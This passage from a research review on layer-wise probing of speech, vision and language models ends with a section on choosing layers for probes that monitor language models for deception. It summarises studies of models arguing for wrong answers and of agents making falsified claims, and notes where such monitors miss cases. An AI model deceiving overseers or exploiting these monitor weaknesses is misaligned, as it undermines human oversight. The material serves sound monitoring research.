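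The k-means score may dip only because the clusters in layers 13 to 17 follow words instead of phones, even if a linear probe could still read phones as easily as before. A second measure makes it less likely that this fully explains the dip. The CCA correlation with embeddings that mostly encode how words sound dips at the same layers, and CCA, unlike k-means, searches for the relevant directions. But the version of CCA in this study gives more weight to directions with more variance, so it may share some of k-means' bias toward them. Linear phone probes at layers 11, 15 and 18 of Large-60k would be a more direct test.

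#### Fine-tuning for transcription

If the return to the input comes from the training target, changing the target should remove it. Pasad and colleagues fine-tuned the models to transcribe speech, and the last layers then moved away from the input instead of towards it. Word identity became easier to read throughout layers 19 to 24 of Large-60k, but phone identity didn't always improve.

The top layers also changed most during fine-tuning, which suggested that they were a poor starting point for transcription. With only ten minutes of labelled speech, resetting the top three layers of Base to random values before fine-tuning cut the word error rate from 49.0% to 44.1%. With ten hours, resetting the top layer cut it from 11.3% to 10.9%.

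Whisper, which OpenAI trained to transcribe speech from the start, also keeps more phonological information near its output than wav2vec 2.0 does. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) used recordings of words in which speakers had shortened a group of consonants. Probe accuracy peaked around layer 9 in both wav2vec 2.0 Base and Whisper-small. It fell sharply after layer 10 in wav2vec 2.0, but declined only moderately in Whisper before levelling off.

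### Moving the peak by changing the target

Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022), in *Comparative Layer-wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, applied CCA to a wider range of 11 models and found the same link between target and depth. In wav2vec 2.0, its multilingual relative XLSR-53 and other models that predict local acoustic features, phone and word information peaked in intermediate layers and dropped in the highest ones. In HuBERT and WavLM, which predict clusters from an intermediate layer, this information was concentrated higher up, and the return towards the input was weaker. An untrained network's vectors changed little from layer to layer, so the architecture alone doesn't produce these patterns.

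One exception is FaST-VGS, which was trained only to match speech with images yet also showed the autoencoder-like pattern. This may be partly because it started from wav2vec 2.0's weights.

wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT also differ in their loss, because wav2vec 2.0 chooses among a sample of codes and HuBERT among all its clusters. To separate the two factors, Huo and Dunbar trained HuBERT for two rounds with its usual loss and for two rounds with wav2vec 2.0's. The choice of loss made little difference, while the round made a large one.

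| CCA score | First round (targets from MFCCs) | Second round (targets from layer 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Phones | fall steeply after layer 9 | no steep fall |
| Words | peak of about 0.60 at layers 6 and 7, then a fall to near the starting level | peak of about 0.66 at layer 9, then a smaller fall |
| Speaker | highest in the final layers | marked drop in the final layers |

Longer training doesn't explain the difference, because a wav2vec 2.0 model trained for as many updates as both rounds together still resembled the first-round models. A third round of HuBERT raised the word scores again and lowered the speaker score in the final layers. The number of clusters remains a confound. It rose from 100 in the first round to 500 in the second, so the targets became finer as well as more abstract.

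Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, followed the change during training. They saved copies of 12-layer HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 models at many points and fitted probes to every layer of each copy. After a first round of 250,000 updates on MFCC clusters, HuBERT's best layer for phonemes was layer 5. After a second round of the same length on the second set of targets, it was layer 9. Linear and MLP probes agreed on both results. Layer 5 led only narrowly, and each model was trained only once, so averages over several layers are better evidence. From the end of the first round to the end of the second, the average phoneme score rose from 0.61 to 0.74 in layers 10 to 12, but only from 0.67 to 0.68 in layers 1 to 3.

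The effect also appears in models trained on Dutch. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained six models on the same 831 hours of speech, using two random seeds each for wav2vec 2.0, first-round HuBERT and second-round HuBERT. They examined nine kinds of structure, from acoustics to syntax, and again found that the level of the training target strongly affects how these are arranged across layers.

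### Speaker identity

The clearest reports of late recovery are about speaker identity. *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chiu, Fung and colleagues, 2025) probed 11 models for six attributes, averaging each layer's activations over an utterance. In several of the larger models, accuracy in identifying speakers fell in the intermediate layers and rose again later. The table gives the best layer for each attribute in five of the models. Layer 0 is the output of the convolutional network.

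| Model (layers) | Speaker | Gender | Pitch | Tempo | Energy | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0-Base (12) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| wav2vec 2.0-Large (24) | 19 | 19 | 1 | 15 | 19 | 15 |
| HuBERT-Large (24) | 3 | 6 | 3 | 24 | 5 | 13 |
| WavLM-Large (24) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 20 | 3 | 10 |
| HuBERT-XLarge (48) | 6 | 7 | 3 | 48 | 12 | 15 |

wav2vec 2.0-Large stands out, with its best speaker accuracy at layer 19 (96.0% on validation data and 96.5% on test data). Its best layer for gender and energy is also 19, which is where phones recovered in Large-60k. That would fit a general return of acoustic detail, although the two studies may have used differently trained versions of the model.

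The test set contained only 200 utterances, so the 95% interval around 96.5% runs from about 93% to 98%, and small dips in the test curves could be noise. Chiu and colleagues chose layer 19 using 23,603 validation utterances, which makes that choice more secure. But those utterances came from the same speakers as the training data, so the probe may have learned to recognise recording conditions as well as voices.

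The probe was an MLP with 500 hidden units, so the limits of a linear probe can't explain the dips. It may have been undertrained, though. One pass through 212,400 training utterances in batches of 1,024 is about 208 updates. If each probe had only one pass, a layer could score poorly because its probe was slow to learn.

#### A dip in a small model

Shen and colleagues found an even deeper dip in the 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 Base, using linear probes on single frames.

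| Layer | 0 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker accuracy (%) | 46.7 | 73.3 | 49.3 | 50.3 | 67.3 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 95.3 |
| Phone accuracy (%) | 52.5 | 65.8 | 75.6 | 74.5 | 76.4 | 73.9 | 56.4 | 58.7 |

With about 46,000 test frames, sampling noise can't explain a fall from 73% to 49%. Speaker accuracy is low in layers 5 to 8, where phone accuracy is near its peak, and highest at layer 12, where phone accuracy is well below its peak. When Shen and colleagues probed a version tuned for transcription, speaker accuracy instead fell towards the later layers. The training-target explanation predicts this, since a transcript doesn't depend on who is speaking.

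#### Studies that find a decline

Other studies find speaker information early in the network and less of it later. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, averaged activations over Mandarin utterances from 20 speakers. Accuracy at identifying the speaker peaked at layer 1 in wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM and at layer 5 in HuBERT, then dropped to about 95% at the last layer in all three. With so few speakers, the scores were too close to 100% to show much about how accuracy changes across layers. In a harder test with 98 speakers, WavLM's accuracy fell from about 97% in layers 0 to 4 to about 76% in layers 9 to 12.

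Two other studies used simpler methods to analyze activations. *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features* (2026) correlated one principal dimension at a time with properties of the voice, and most correlations were strongest in layers 1 to 10. *INSPIRE* (2026) used activations to retrieve speech recordings. On a dataset that tests speaker information, retrieval worked best with activations from the lower to middle layers of HuBERT-Large and WavLM-Large, and got worse in later layers.

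For HuBERT and WavLM, these results mostly agree with those of Chiu and colleagues, who also found the best speaker layers early in those models. Speaker information can recover in later layers but remain below its early peak. The decline also matches the one in Huo and Dunbar's second-round models.

The results for wav2vec 2.0 Base are harder to reconcile. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (2024) also probed single frames, and found that speaker accuracy in the later layers was lower than in an untrained network. Like Shen and colleagues, Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026) used linear probes and the same collection of English audiobooks in *InsideSSL*, but they report that speaker accuracy decreases in the deeper layers.

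The way the researchers fitted their probes may explain part of this conflict. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda found that the entropy of Base's activations collapses at layer 11, as a few directions come to dominate. Gradient training learns slowly from the remaining low-variance directions, so their probes, which used early stopping, could have missed a speaker signal there. Shen and colleagues used ridge classifiers and tuned the penalty on large weights over nine values, which makes it easier to use low-variance directions. CCA doesn't depend on gradient training either, and Huo and Dunbar's CCA scores for wav2vec 2.0 followed the first-round pattern, with speaker information strongest at the end. Fitting both kinds of probe to the same activations, after rescaling them to equal variance in every direction, would test this explanation.

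Shen and colleagues' result could also be too high. They took up to 15 frames from each recording, and if frames from the same recording ended up in both the training and test sets, the probe could have scored well partly by recognising the recording. Huo and Dunbar treated each utterance as a single example, which makes their agreement more valuable.

#### Why speaker information might return

The acoustic target only partly explains speaker identity. wav2vec 2.0's candidates all come from the same recording, usually of one person, so knowing who is speaking doesn't by itself help the model choose among them. The codes may still depend on the voice, because the same vowel sounds different from different speakers. If they do, the model would need some of that detail to match them.

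Chiu and colleagues also report late recoveries in HuBERT-XLarge, the only 48-layer model in their study, although its target isn't purely acoustic. HuBERT's clusters may carry more information about the speaker than their role suggests. Zhou and colleagues sorted HuBERT's layer 6 activations into 500 clusters and counted how often each occurred in an utterance. The counts alone were enough to identify the speaker 87.3% of the time. A model that predicts clusters like these might therefore need some speaker information near its output.

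The final layers of wav2vec 2.0 also behave unusually, which affects how to interpret any recovery found there. The training loss is computed only on masked frames, but most layer studies give the model complete recordings. Pasad and colleagues found that at least one of the last two layers broke the trend of the earlier layers, and that this break disappeared when they masked the input and analyzed only the masked segments. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda found a break at the same depth when they trained decoders to reconstruct a recording's spectrogram from one layer and applied them unchanged to other layers. Linguistic content survived well across layers 1 to 10 of wav2vec 2.0 Base, with a sharp break at layer 11. The jump in speaker accuracy at layer 12 might therefore look different on masked input.

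### Pitch as heard and pitch relative to the speaker

A dip can develop during training, as it does for pitch. Tanibata and colleagues used a probe to predict the absolute pitch of single frames from speakers not in its training data. Predictions from the lowest layers were accurate from early in training, and by the end their R² (the share of variance explained) was 0.89 in HuBERT and 0.92 in wav2vec 2.0. The middle layers got worse as training went on, which made the curve across depth increasingly U-shaped. In HuBERT, the average R² for layers 5 to 8 fell from 0.85 at the end of the first round to 0.78 at the end of the second, with a low of about 0.69 at layer 8. wav2vec 2.0 developed the same dip earlier and more strongly, so HuBERT's change of target can't be the cause.

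The middle layers do slightly better on relative pitch, which is whether a frame is high or low for that speaker. Scores were between 0.80 and 0.86 at every layer, peaking at layer 5 in wav2vec 2.0 and layer 7 in HuBERT. Tanibata and colleagues infer that the middle layers turn pitch into a more abstract form. A man and a woman who both raise their pitch at the end of a question produce different frequencies but a similar relative pitch, which is probably more useful for recognising the question.

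Other properties hardly change with depth. By the end of training, scores for detecting the boundary between two phones ranged from about 0.73 to 0.79 across the layers of the two models. Word stress was also easy to detect in most layers, but in wav2vec 2.0 its score fell from 0.88 at layer 8 to 0.64 in the top two layers. The stress test is the least reliable of the five tests because it used under five minutes of speech from ten people.

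### A language model that receives raw audio

Most language models that accept speech first process it with a separate network, but Google's Gemma-4-12B does not. It cuts the waveform into 40-millisecond frames, converts each one to a vector with a single linear projection, and processes the vectors in the same 48 layers it uses for text. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to all of these layers, using 4,620 recordings of read English.

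| Property | Best layer | Best score | Layer 24 | Layer 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch (R²) | 4 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Speaker (accuracy) | 6 | 99.7% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Phone (F1, 57 classes) | 11 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Readability generally starts to decline around layers 10 to 12. By the end, speaker identification has fallen almost to chance (0.2%), but pitch is still partly readable, and a probe can still detect above chance whether a frame is voiced (produced with vibrating vocal cords), with an F1 score of 0.62. Averaging can't be the only reason for the decline, because the speaker probe reads an average over the whole recording while the phone probe reads single frames.

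The speaker's gender is still readable long after the speaker's identity has faded. Its score peaks at 0.998 at layer 8 and stays within 5% of that until layer 33. The paper also reports 0.998 for the final layer. If both figures are right, the score drops after layer 33 and later recovers, but one of them may be an error.

Neither phones nor speaker identity returns in Gemma's last layers. The training-target explanation predicts this if the model learns to predict only text, because its output then doesn't have to match the input sound. But this result comes from one model tested on clean read speech, and a nonlinear probe might find more in the deep layers.

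### Clusters of words

Clusters found without labels also fade near the top of speech models. In *From Words to Waves*, Ersoy, Mousi and colleagues averaged speech activations over each word and used k-means to sort the results into 600 clusters at every layer. They counted a cluster as matching a category, such as a part of speech, if at least 90% of its words belonged to that category. Their score is the average of the share of clusters that match a category and the share of categories matched by at least one cluster.

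In HuBERT and two models trained on both speech and text, few clusters from speech input matched linguistic categories in the early layers. Matches appeared in the middle layers, peaked in the upper ones and declined at the top. In BERT, a text model, clusters matched word endings from the first layers, and matches with parts of speech and meaning peaked in the middle. Unlike a text model, which receives words already separated, a speech model must first group the sounds that belong together.

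A low score in an early layer may only mean that the clusters there group words by sound, mixing nouns with verbs. One HuBERT cluster, for example, contained names beginning with the sound "j".

Fine-tuning can create new clusters in a network's last layers. When Ersoy and colleagues fine-tuned larger versions of HuBERT and BERT to classify sentiment, words from positive or negative sentences formed clusters there in both models. HuBERT's sentiment clusters were mostly positive, and it was worse than BERT at recognising negative sentences (87.5% against 93.2%). The speech came from a synthetic voice, so it may have lacked some of the cues that people use to express negative feelings.

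Training can also remove a peak from the middle of a network. Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots (2025), in *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding*, compared wav2vec 2.0 Base with FaST-VGS+, which starts from the same weights and continues training on speech paired with images. They tested how well nine groups of words with related meanings, such as vegetables and vehicles, formed separate clusters. In wav2vec 2.0, the score peaked at layer 7. FaST-VGS+ had no such peak and generally scored lower, even though similar training with images improved the clusters in BERT.

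Unlike Ersoy and colleagues, Sauter and colleagues used the labels to find the eight dimensions that best separated the groups, and only then measured the clusters. Their result is therefore closer to that of a refitted probe. With 117 words and 768 dimensions, such a projection can find groups that don't exist. Repeating the analysis with shuffled labels would show how much of the peak at layer 7 comes from overfitting. Overfitting alone can't easily explain why the peak disappears after training with images, because both models have the same number of dimensions and both tests used the same words. The clusters also deteriorated more in layers where this training changed the relevant dimensions more. The extra training seems to have disrupted a structure that wav2vec 2.0 already had, while making word identity more prominent.

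## Vision models: late decline and the search for recoveries

In an image classifier, the shape of a concept's curve depends on how closely the concept is related to the classes the network learned to output. In Konz and colleagues' networks, for example, the curve for snakes rose steadily, while the curve for a texture rose and then fell. Konz and colleagues suggest that the texture fades because later layers merge it into larger concepts related to the labels.

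Konz and colleagues also traced the probes back to the training images that influenced them most. For the snake probe, these were images with snake-like textures in an early layer and images of whole snakes in deeper layers. When they removed the 10,000 most influential images and retrained the networks, probe accuracy in the third of the network's four stages stayed the same, so no small set of images was essential. The evidence is stronger for snakes, which had 170 test images, than for the texture, which had far fewer.

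### Colours early, objects late

Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) found that they build up from small details, as convolutional networks do, even though their attention can combine distant parts of the image from the first layer. The study covered four 12-layer models with the same architecture but different training: a supervised classifier, CLIP, DINOv2 (which learns from unlabelled images) and MAE (which fills in hidden patches).

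Dorszewski and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect to label the 768 MLP output neurons in each layer. This tool runs a large set of images through the network and gives each neuron the English word that best fits the images that activate it most. They then kept the neurons whose labels fitted better than the layer's average, which left about 320 per layer.

Colours were the main category in the first layer and had almost vanished by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. The number of different labels roughly doubled from fewer than 100 as depth increased. Early neurons often shared a label; for example, 19 neurons in the supervised model's first layer were labelled "green".

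*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) reports similar depths for a 12-layer CLIP model. Colours and textures peaked at layers 2 to 5, and objects and activities at layers 9 to 12, with little difference across eight datasets. Both studies take their categories from CLIP-Dissect, so their agreement is not fully independent.

Neither result shows that colour becomes unreadable. A last layer with no colour neurons may add no colour information to what the residual stream already contains, and Kim and colleagues could read colours with probes throughout the networks they tested.

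The concepts a layer adds also depend on the task. Dorszewski and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models to classify blood cells, a task in which colour and shape matter most. Afterwards, the share of neurons labelled with colours and textures was higher, and the share labelled with objects, animals and plants was lower.

### Reading several layers to spot unfamiliar images

Meza De la Jara and colleagues mainly wanted to detect images that belong to none of a model's known classes. They took the part of the network that normally turns the last layer's output into class scores, applied it unchanged to every layer, and treated low confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar image. For most of the models, the last layer was the best single layer. This is expected because the scoring part was made for that layer, so the result is weak evidence that earlier layers hold less information.

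Combining layers gives a better idea of what the earlier ones contain. Detectors of unfamiliar images are usually scored by the share of those images they miss when they accept 95% of the familiar ones. With CLIP ViT-B/16 and ImageNet as the familiar set, averaging the confidence over a few selected layers cut this share from 42.3% to 30.7%. The share fell most on pictures of textures, from 57.3% to 25.5%, which fits with textures peaking early. On one collection of scenes, however, it rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. Some of the benefit may come from averaging alone, since randomly chosen layers did about as well on average, though much less consistently.

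### One classifier on four datasets

Skean and colleagues, who found that middle layers work best in language models, reported that most vision models do best at the last layer. They concluded that middle layers have an advantage only in models trained to predict the next piece of the input. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Layer by Layer, Module by Module* that those vision tests used only ImageNet, which was part of the models' pretraining data. They suspected that the last layers would do worse on less familiar images.

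To test this, they took a 12-layer vision transformer with 86 million parameters, pretrained to classify the 14 million images of ImageNet-21k, and fitted linear probes to every layer on 11 datasets. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on each dataset and probed the copies in the same way. In the fine-tuned copies, accuracy rose towards the last layer on every dataset. In the original model, the last layers did well on familiar kinds of image but worse on less familiar ones, where accuracy rose through the earlier layers and then fell.

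Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, extended the work to 15 models with 22 million to 7 billion parameters. The models came from four families: supervised ViTs, DINOv2, DINOv3 and AIMv2, which learns by generating image patches and text. They ran nearly 90,000 probe evaluations across 18 datasets, reading from eight places within each layer.

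The table shows its results for the 86-million-parameter model on four datasets: Flowers102 (photographs of flowers), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and two altered versions of CIFAR-10, one with reduced contrast and one with speckle noise. The fine-tuned accuracy is a rough guide to how unfamiliar the images are. "Best location" is the highest accuracy at any of the 96 places tested (eight in each of 12 layers).

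| Dataset | Fine-tuned model | Last layer's output | Best location | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 98.6% | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 91.4% | 92.2% | 0.8 |
| Low contrast | 97.2% | 82.2% | 84.2% | 2.0 |
| Speckle noise | 89.6% | 60.1% | 70.6% | 10.5 |

Of the 2,000 images in the speckle-noise test set, a probe on the last layer's output classifies 1,202 correctly, and a probe at the best location classifies 1,412 correctly. Moving the probe there therefore removes about a quarter of the errors and closes about a third of the gap to the fine-tuned model.

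The 70.6% is somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best location by its test accuracy. One measurement on 2,000 images has a standard error of about 1 point, so the highest measured accuracy among 96 equally good locations would exceed their true accuracy by about 2.5 points if the errors were independent. That could account for a quarter of the 10.5-point gain, but not most of it. On Flowers102 and CIFAR-10, the gains are too small to show that any location beats the last layer.

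### How much the mismatch explains

In their smaller study, Odonnat and colleagues call the mismatch between pretraining and test images the primary cause of the late decline. In the larger one, they describe their findings on mismatch as observational, which is safer because each line of evidence has a gap.

Fine-tuning, for example, exposes the network to the new images and also trains it to output the labels that the probe tests for. As with Alain and Bengio's classifiers, training on those labels alone could make probe accuracy rise steadily across the layers. To separate the two effects, one could continue training the model on noisy images with its original ImageNet labels, then probe for the ten CIFAR-10 classes. If the late decline disappeared, unfamiliar images would be the likely cause.

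The larger study also found that datasets with more errors at the last layer gain more from a better reading location, with a rank correlation of 0.87. This is partly arithmetic, since a probe that is already 99.7% accurate can't gain more than 0.3 points. As a share of the errors, the gains in the table are 18%, 9%, 11% and 26%, a much less regular pattern than the gains in points.

A stronger test kept the classes the same and changed only the images. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on images with five kinds of corruption at three levels of severity. As the corruption got worse, the gain from choosing a better location grew and the best location moved to earlier layers. Because the probes were trained only on clean images, the result shows that earlier layers change less under corruption, not that the last layers have lost the information.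 The speckle-noise result in the table partly addresses whether they have, because its probe was trained on noisy images as well.

Models with more pretraining gained less from choosing the best location. Errors fell by 15.7% in the supervised ViTs, which had the least pretraining, and by 7.6% in DINOv3, which had the most. This fits the idea that broader training leaves fewer images unlike the training data, although the families also differ in architecture and training method. Even in DINOv3, the best layers for Quickdraw, a collection of simple line drawings, came before the last.

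The mismatch and the training target are probably parts of the same explanation. The last layers of a classifier specialise in separating its training classes, and may compress differences that don't help with this. Those classes are close to what a probe is meant to detect in photographs of familiar objects, but with noisy images or line drawings, the last layers may compress some of the differences the probe depends on.

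### Eight places to read within a layer

A probe's accuracy at a given layer depends on where in the layer researchers read the vectors. In these transformers, a layer rescales the stream before attention and again before the MLP. In the MLP, a matrix W₁ expands each vector to about four times as many entries, an activation function changes each entry separately, and a second matrix W₂ compresses the result to the original number of entries. Most studies probe the layer's output, the stream after the MLP has added its result.

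The table shows the best accuracy over all layers at each point in the smaller study.

| Where the probe reads | Flowers102 | CIFAR-10 | Low contrast | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After first rescaling | 96.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% | 59.8% |
| Attention output | 96.3% | 92.0% | 74.6% | 61.9% |
| Stream after attention | 96.6% | 92.2% | 78.3% | 60.3% |
| After second rescaling | 96.6% | 92.2% | 79.1% | 60.0% |
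| MLP, expanded | 96.4% | 92.3% | 78.2% | 59.9% |
| MLP, after activation function | 91.6% | 85.3% | 80.2% | 63.4% |
| MLP output | 95.2% | 90.0% | 70.9% | 58.0% |
| Layer output | 96.6% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 59.8% |

The values inside the MLP, just after the activation function, gave the best accuracy on seven of the 11 datasets, including all five with corrupted images. The MLP's output gave the worst accuracy on eight.

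Some of these differences must come from fitting the probes. If a is the vector after the activation function, the MLP's output is W₂a, apart from a constant, and a linear probe with weights w on that output calculates

$$w\cdot(W_2a)=(W_2^{\top}w)\cdot a .$$

The right-hand side is also a linear probe, applied directly to a, so a linear probe on a can match any linear probe on the MLP's output. Yet on CIFAR-10 the probe on a was 4.7 points less accurate. The classes can't be less linearly separable in a than in the output, so the probe on a must have been harder to fit, perhaps because it had four times as many weights.

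By the same reasoning, expanding a vector with W₁ normally neither adds nor removes anything that a linear probe can use, so any difference between the probe's accuracy just before and just after the expansion is a rough measure of this fitting error. In the five corrupted datasets, the two accuracies differed by less than 1 point, while the post-activation vector led the layer's output by 1.6 to 3.7 points, so that lead is probably real. For clip art and sketches, the fitting error was at least as large as the lead.

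In the larger study, Odonnat and colleagues checked whether the post-activation vector does well only because it has more dimensions than the layer's output. In the last layer of the 307-million-parameter ViT, average accuracy over 18 datasets was 68.2% after the activation function, 64.3% just before it and 66.0% at the layer's output. The vectors before and after the function have the same number of dimensions, so that number can't explain the difference in accuracy between them. The post-activation vector gave the highest accuracy in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, and the layer's output in only 5.9%.

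The shape of the depth curve also depends on where the probe reads. On unfamiliar images, Odonnat and colleagues found that accuracy after the MLP's activation function was highest in the middle layers and fell sharply in the last ones, while accuracy in the residual stream was lower but more stable. This is expected from the stream's additive design, since activations inside an MLP reflect only what that layer is computing. On speckle noise, accuracy in the last layer of the 86-million-parameter model was 60.1% at the layer's output and 49.6% inside its MLP. Probing only the MLP would greatly overstate how much the network had lost.

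The position a probe reads from also matters. The smaller study probed the classification token, and the larger one probed the average of the image patches. On speckle noise, the best accuracy for the same model was 63.4% from the classification token and 70.6% from the patches. The larger study also rescaled each dimension before fitting its probes, so position may not explain the whole difference.

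Language models show a similar effect at a different point. In nine models tested on 24 text classification tasks, reading after the second rescaling at 60% of depth beat the last layer's output by an average of 2.4 points. Reading the layer's output at the same depth gained only 0.5 points. Rescaling gives the token vectors similar lengths before they are averaged, so it may stop a few very large ones from dominating the average. The researchers left out special tokens such as the start-of-text marker, where massive activations usually occur. Qwen3 adds no such marker by default, so its massive activations can fall on an ordinary word, and two Qwen3 models had the largest gains.

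### Separation in images and text

Probes ask whether a boundary can separate a concept from everything else. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, instead draw a region around the concept's examples and check how many other examples fall inside. The region, which they call a capsule, contains all vectors within a certain angle of the examples' average direction and within a certain range of lengths. With ρ⁺ for the share of new positive examples inside the capsule and ρ⁻ for the share of negative ones, the score is

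$$\mathrm{Dis}=\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^++\rho^-}.$$

A score of 0.5 means that the capsule contains positive and negative examples equally often, and 1 means that it contains no negative ones.

The score for 1,000 visual concepts, such as objects marked in photographs, rose sharply towards the last layers of several image encoders. The score for text concepts in Qwen2.5-1.5B generally fell with depth, most clearly for concepts defined by particular words.

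This contrast partly reflects the kinds of concept being compared, as well as the difference between images and text. A word-based concept is easy to identify in early layers, where a token's vector is still close to its embedding. Rizwan and colleagues also found, using probes, that token identity was clearest there. An object in a photograph covers many patches, which the network has to combine before the object can be identified. A fairer comparison would use text concepts that depend on a whole passage.

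The image scores are also very low. Averaged over layers, they ranged from 0.503 to 0.551 across models and components. In the best case, a CLIP encoder, the capsules contained 94% of new positive examples and, by the formula, about 77% of negative ones. One reason for the low scores is that the most unusual of the 50 examples used to fit a capsule sets its width. A linear probe could separate the same concepts much better, so a low score is weak evidence about whether a concept is decodable. The late rise means that examples of a concept become more tightly grouped, which is closer to being clusterable.

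Training seems to produce this late grouping. When Tang and colleagues trained a CLIP model from scratch, the capsules in its last block narrowed from a width of about 0.61 to 0.28 (measured as one minus the cosine), while those in blocks 2 to 8 widened.

### Is there a recovery?

The vision evidence mostly shows that concepts either become steadily easier to read across layers or become easier and then harder to read. None of these studies describes a concept that refitted probes could read well at one layer, less well at a later one, and well again after that.

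DINOv2 comes closest to a dip and recovery. Dorszewski and colleagues used a model trained on human ratings to score the visual complexity of the images that most activated each MLP neuron. Complexity rose steadily with depth in the other three transformers, but in DINOv2 it peaked in the middle layers, fell slightly and rose again in the last layer. These scores reflect only the neurons' strongest responses, so they don't show that any concept became harder to read. DINOv2 also did unusually well at layer 3 in Meza De la Jara and colleagues' detection test, but that test used a fixed reader.

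#### From image encoder to language model

Vision-language models are a natural place to look for recoveries, because they pass the output of an image encoder to a language model. A concept might be hard to read at the end of the encoder and easier again in the language layers. The language model can make a visual concept easier to read, but by the data processing inequality it can't restore information that the encoder has lost. It can still infer a concept from context, so if a picture shows a kitchen, it may represent "oven" even when the encoder has passed on nothing about an oven.

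Changing where a concept is read can also look like a loss. LLaVA-1.5 gives its language model the patch vectors from the encoder's second-last layer, but not the classification token. In LLaVA, Tang and colleagues' average score was 0.530 at the classification token, 0.506 at the patches and 0.503 after the projector that connects the two networks. A curve from the classification token to the projector would show a drop, but the language model never receives that token. The scores are too close to chance, and averaged over too many layers, to show whether a concept fades in the encoder and returns later.

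Accuracy can fall again within the language model, as it did for direction and orientation in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Researchers could look for a recovery across the whole model by fitting a new probe in each layer of the encoder and the language model, always at the same image patches. Repeating the test with the object edited out of the picture would show how much the language model was guessing.

#### Image generators

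Image generators may be more likely to show a recovery because they output images. If the training target brings detail back near the output, as it seems to in wav2vec 2.0, colour and fine texture should fade in the middle of a generator and become readable again near its end.

MAE and AIMv2 learn by using a separate decoder to produce missing or later parts of an image. The studies of these models covered only the encoder, so they left out the layers where a recovery would be most likely.

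Many image generators also have shortcuts that carry activations from early layers directly to late ones. A colour could then return through a shortcut even if the middle layers had lost it completely. The data processing inequality would still hold, because the network's full state at that depth includes the activations in the shortcuts. Cutting the shortcuts, or replacing their contents with activations from another image, would show whether the late layers had rebuilt the colour from the middle layers or received it through the shortcuts.

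## Choosing layers for probes of safety-relevant features

Anyone who wants to monitor a language model for deception, harmful intent or awareness of being tested has to decide which layer to read. Researchers usually run a sweep, fitting a probe at every layer and keeping the one with the best score. Henry describes this search for a single "best layer" as the dominant practice in research on concept directions.

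A layer sweep can pick the wrong layer when probe accuracy peaks at several layers, because the peaks may reflect different properties that coincide in the training data. Suppose every lie in a training set is a denial. A probe on an early layer might separate lies from honest answers by their wording, and a probe on a later layer by whether they contradict something earlier in the conversation. Both probes could score about 95%, and a one-point difference would decide which to use, but only the later probe would work on lies that aren't denials.

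Concept directions rotate from layer to layer, so a probe applied even one layer off loses accuracy. This mistake is easy to make when papers number layers differently. *Geometric Evolution Maps* reports an average rotation of 45 degrees per layer. At that rate, a probe that separates two bell-shaped classes with 98% accuracy would reach only 92% at the next layer.

### Deception probes at different depths

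In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had four Qwen 2.5 models and two DeepSeek reasoning models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, argue for right or wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Linear probes at the last token of the argument were close to 50% accurate at telling the two apart in the early layers. Accuracy peaked about two-thirds of the way through the layers, then declined slightly. The peak was below 70% in the smallest models, about 80% in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models and about 90% in the larger DeepSeek model. Because the prompts told the models which answer to defend, the probes may detect arguments for a wrong answer rather than an intention to deceive.

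*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) probed Llama-3.3-70B much earlier, at layer 22 of 80, and its probe still reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of unrelated chat, the probe detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

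A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most positive cases when the false alarm rate has to be low. *AgentDecept* (2026) used a probe on layer 27 of GLM-4.7-Flash to detect falsified claims by AI agents, with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the positive cases at a false alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, whereas a monitor uses one, so a sweep should compare each layer's detection rate at the false alarm rate the monitor must meet. The agents in this test ran on Gemini, and GLM only processed their transcripts, so the result shows that GLM's activations can reveal deception in another model's text. That is easier to establish than whether they can reveal GLM's own deception.

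#### The same two depths on four kinds of lie

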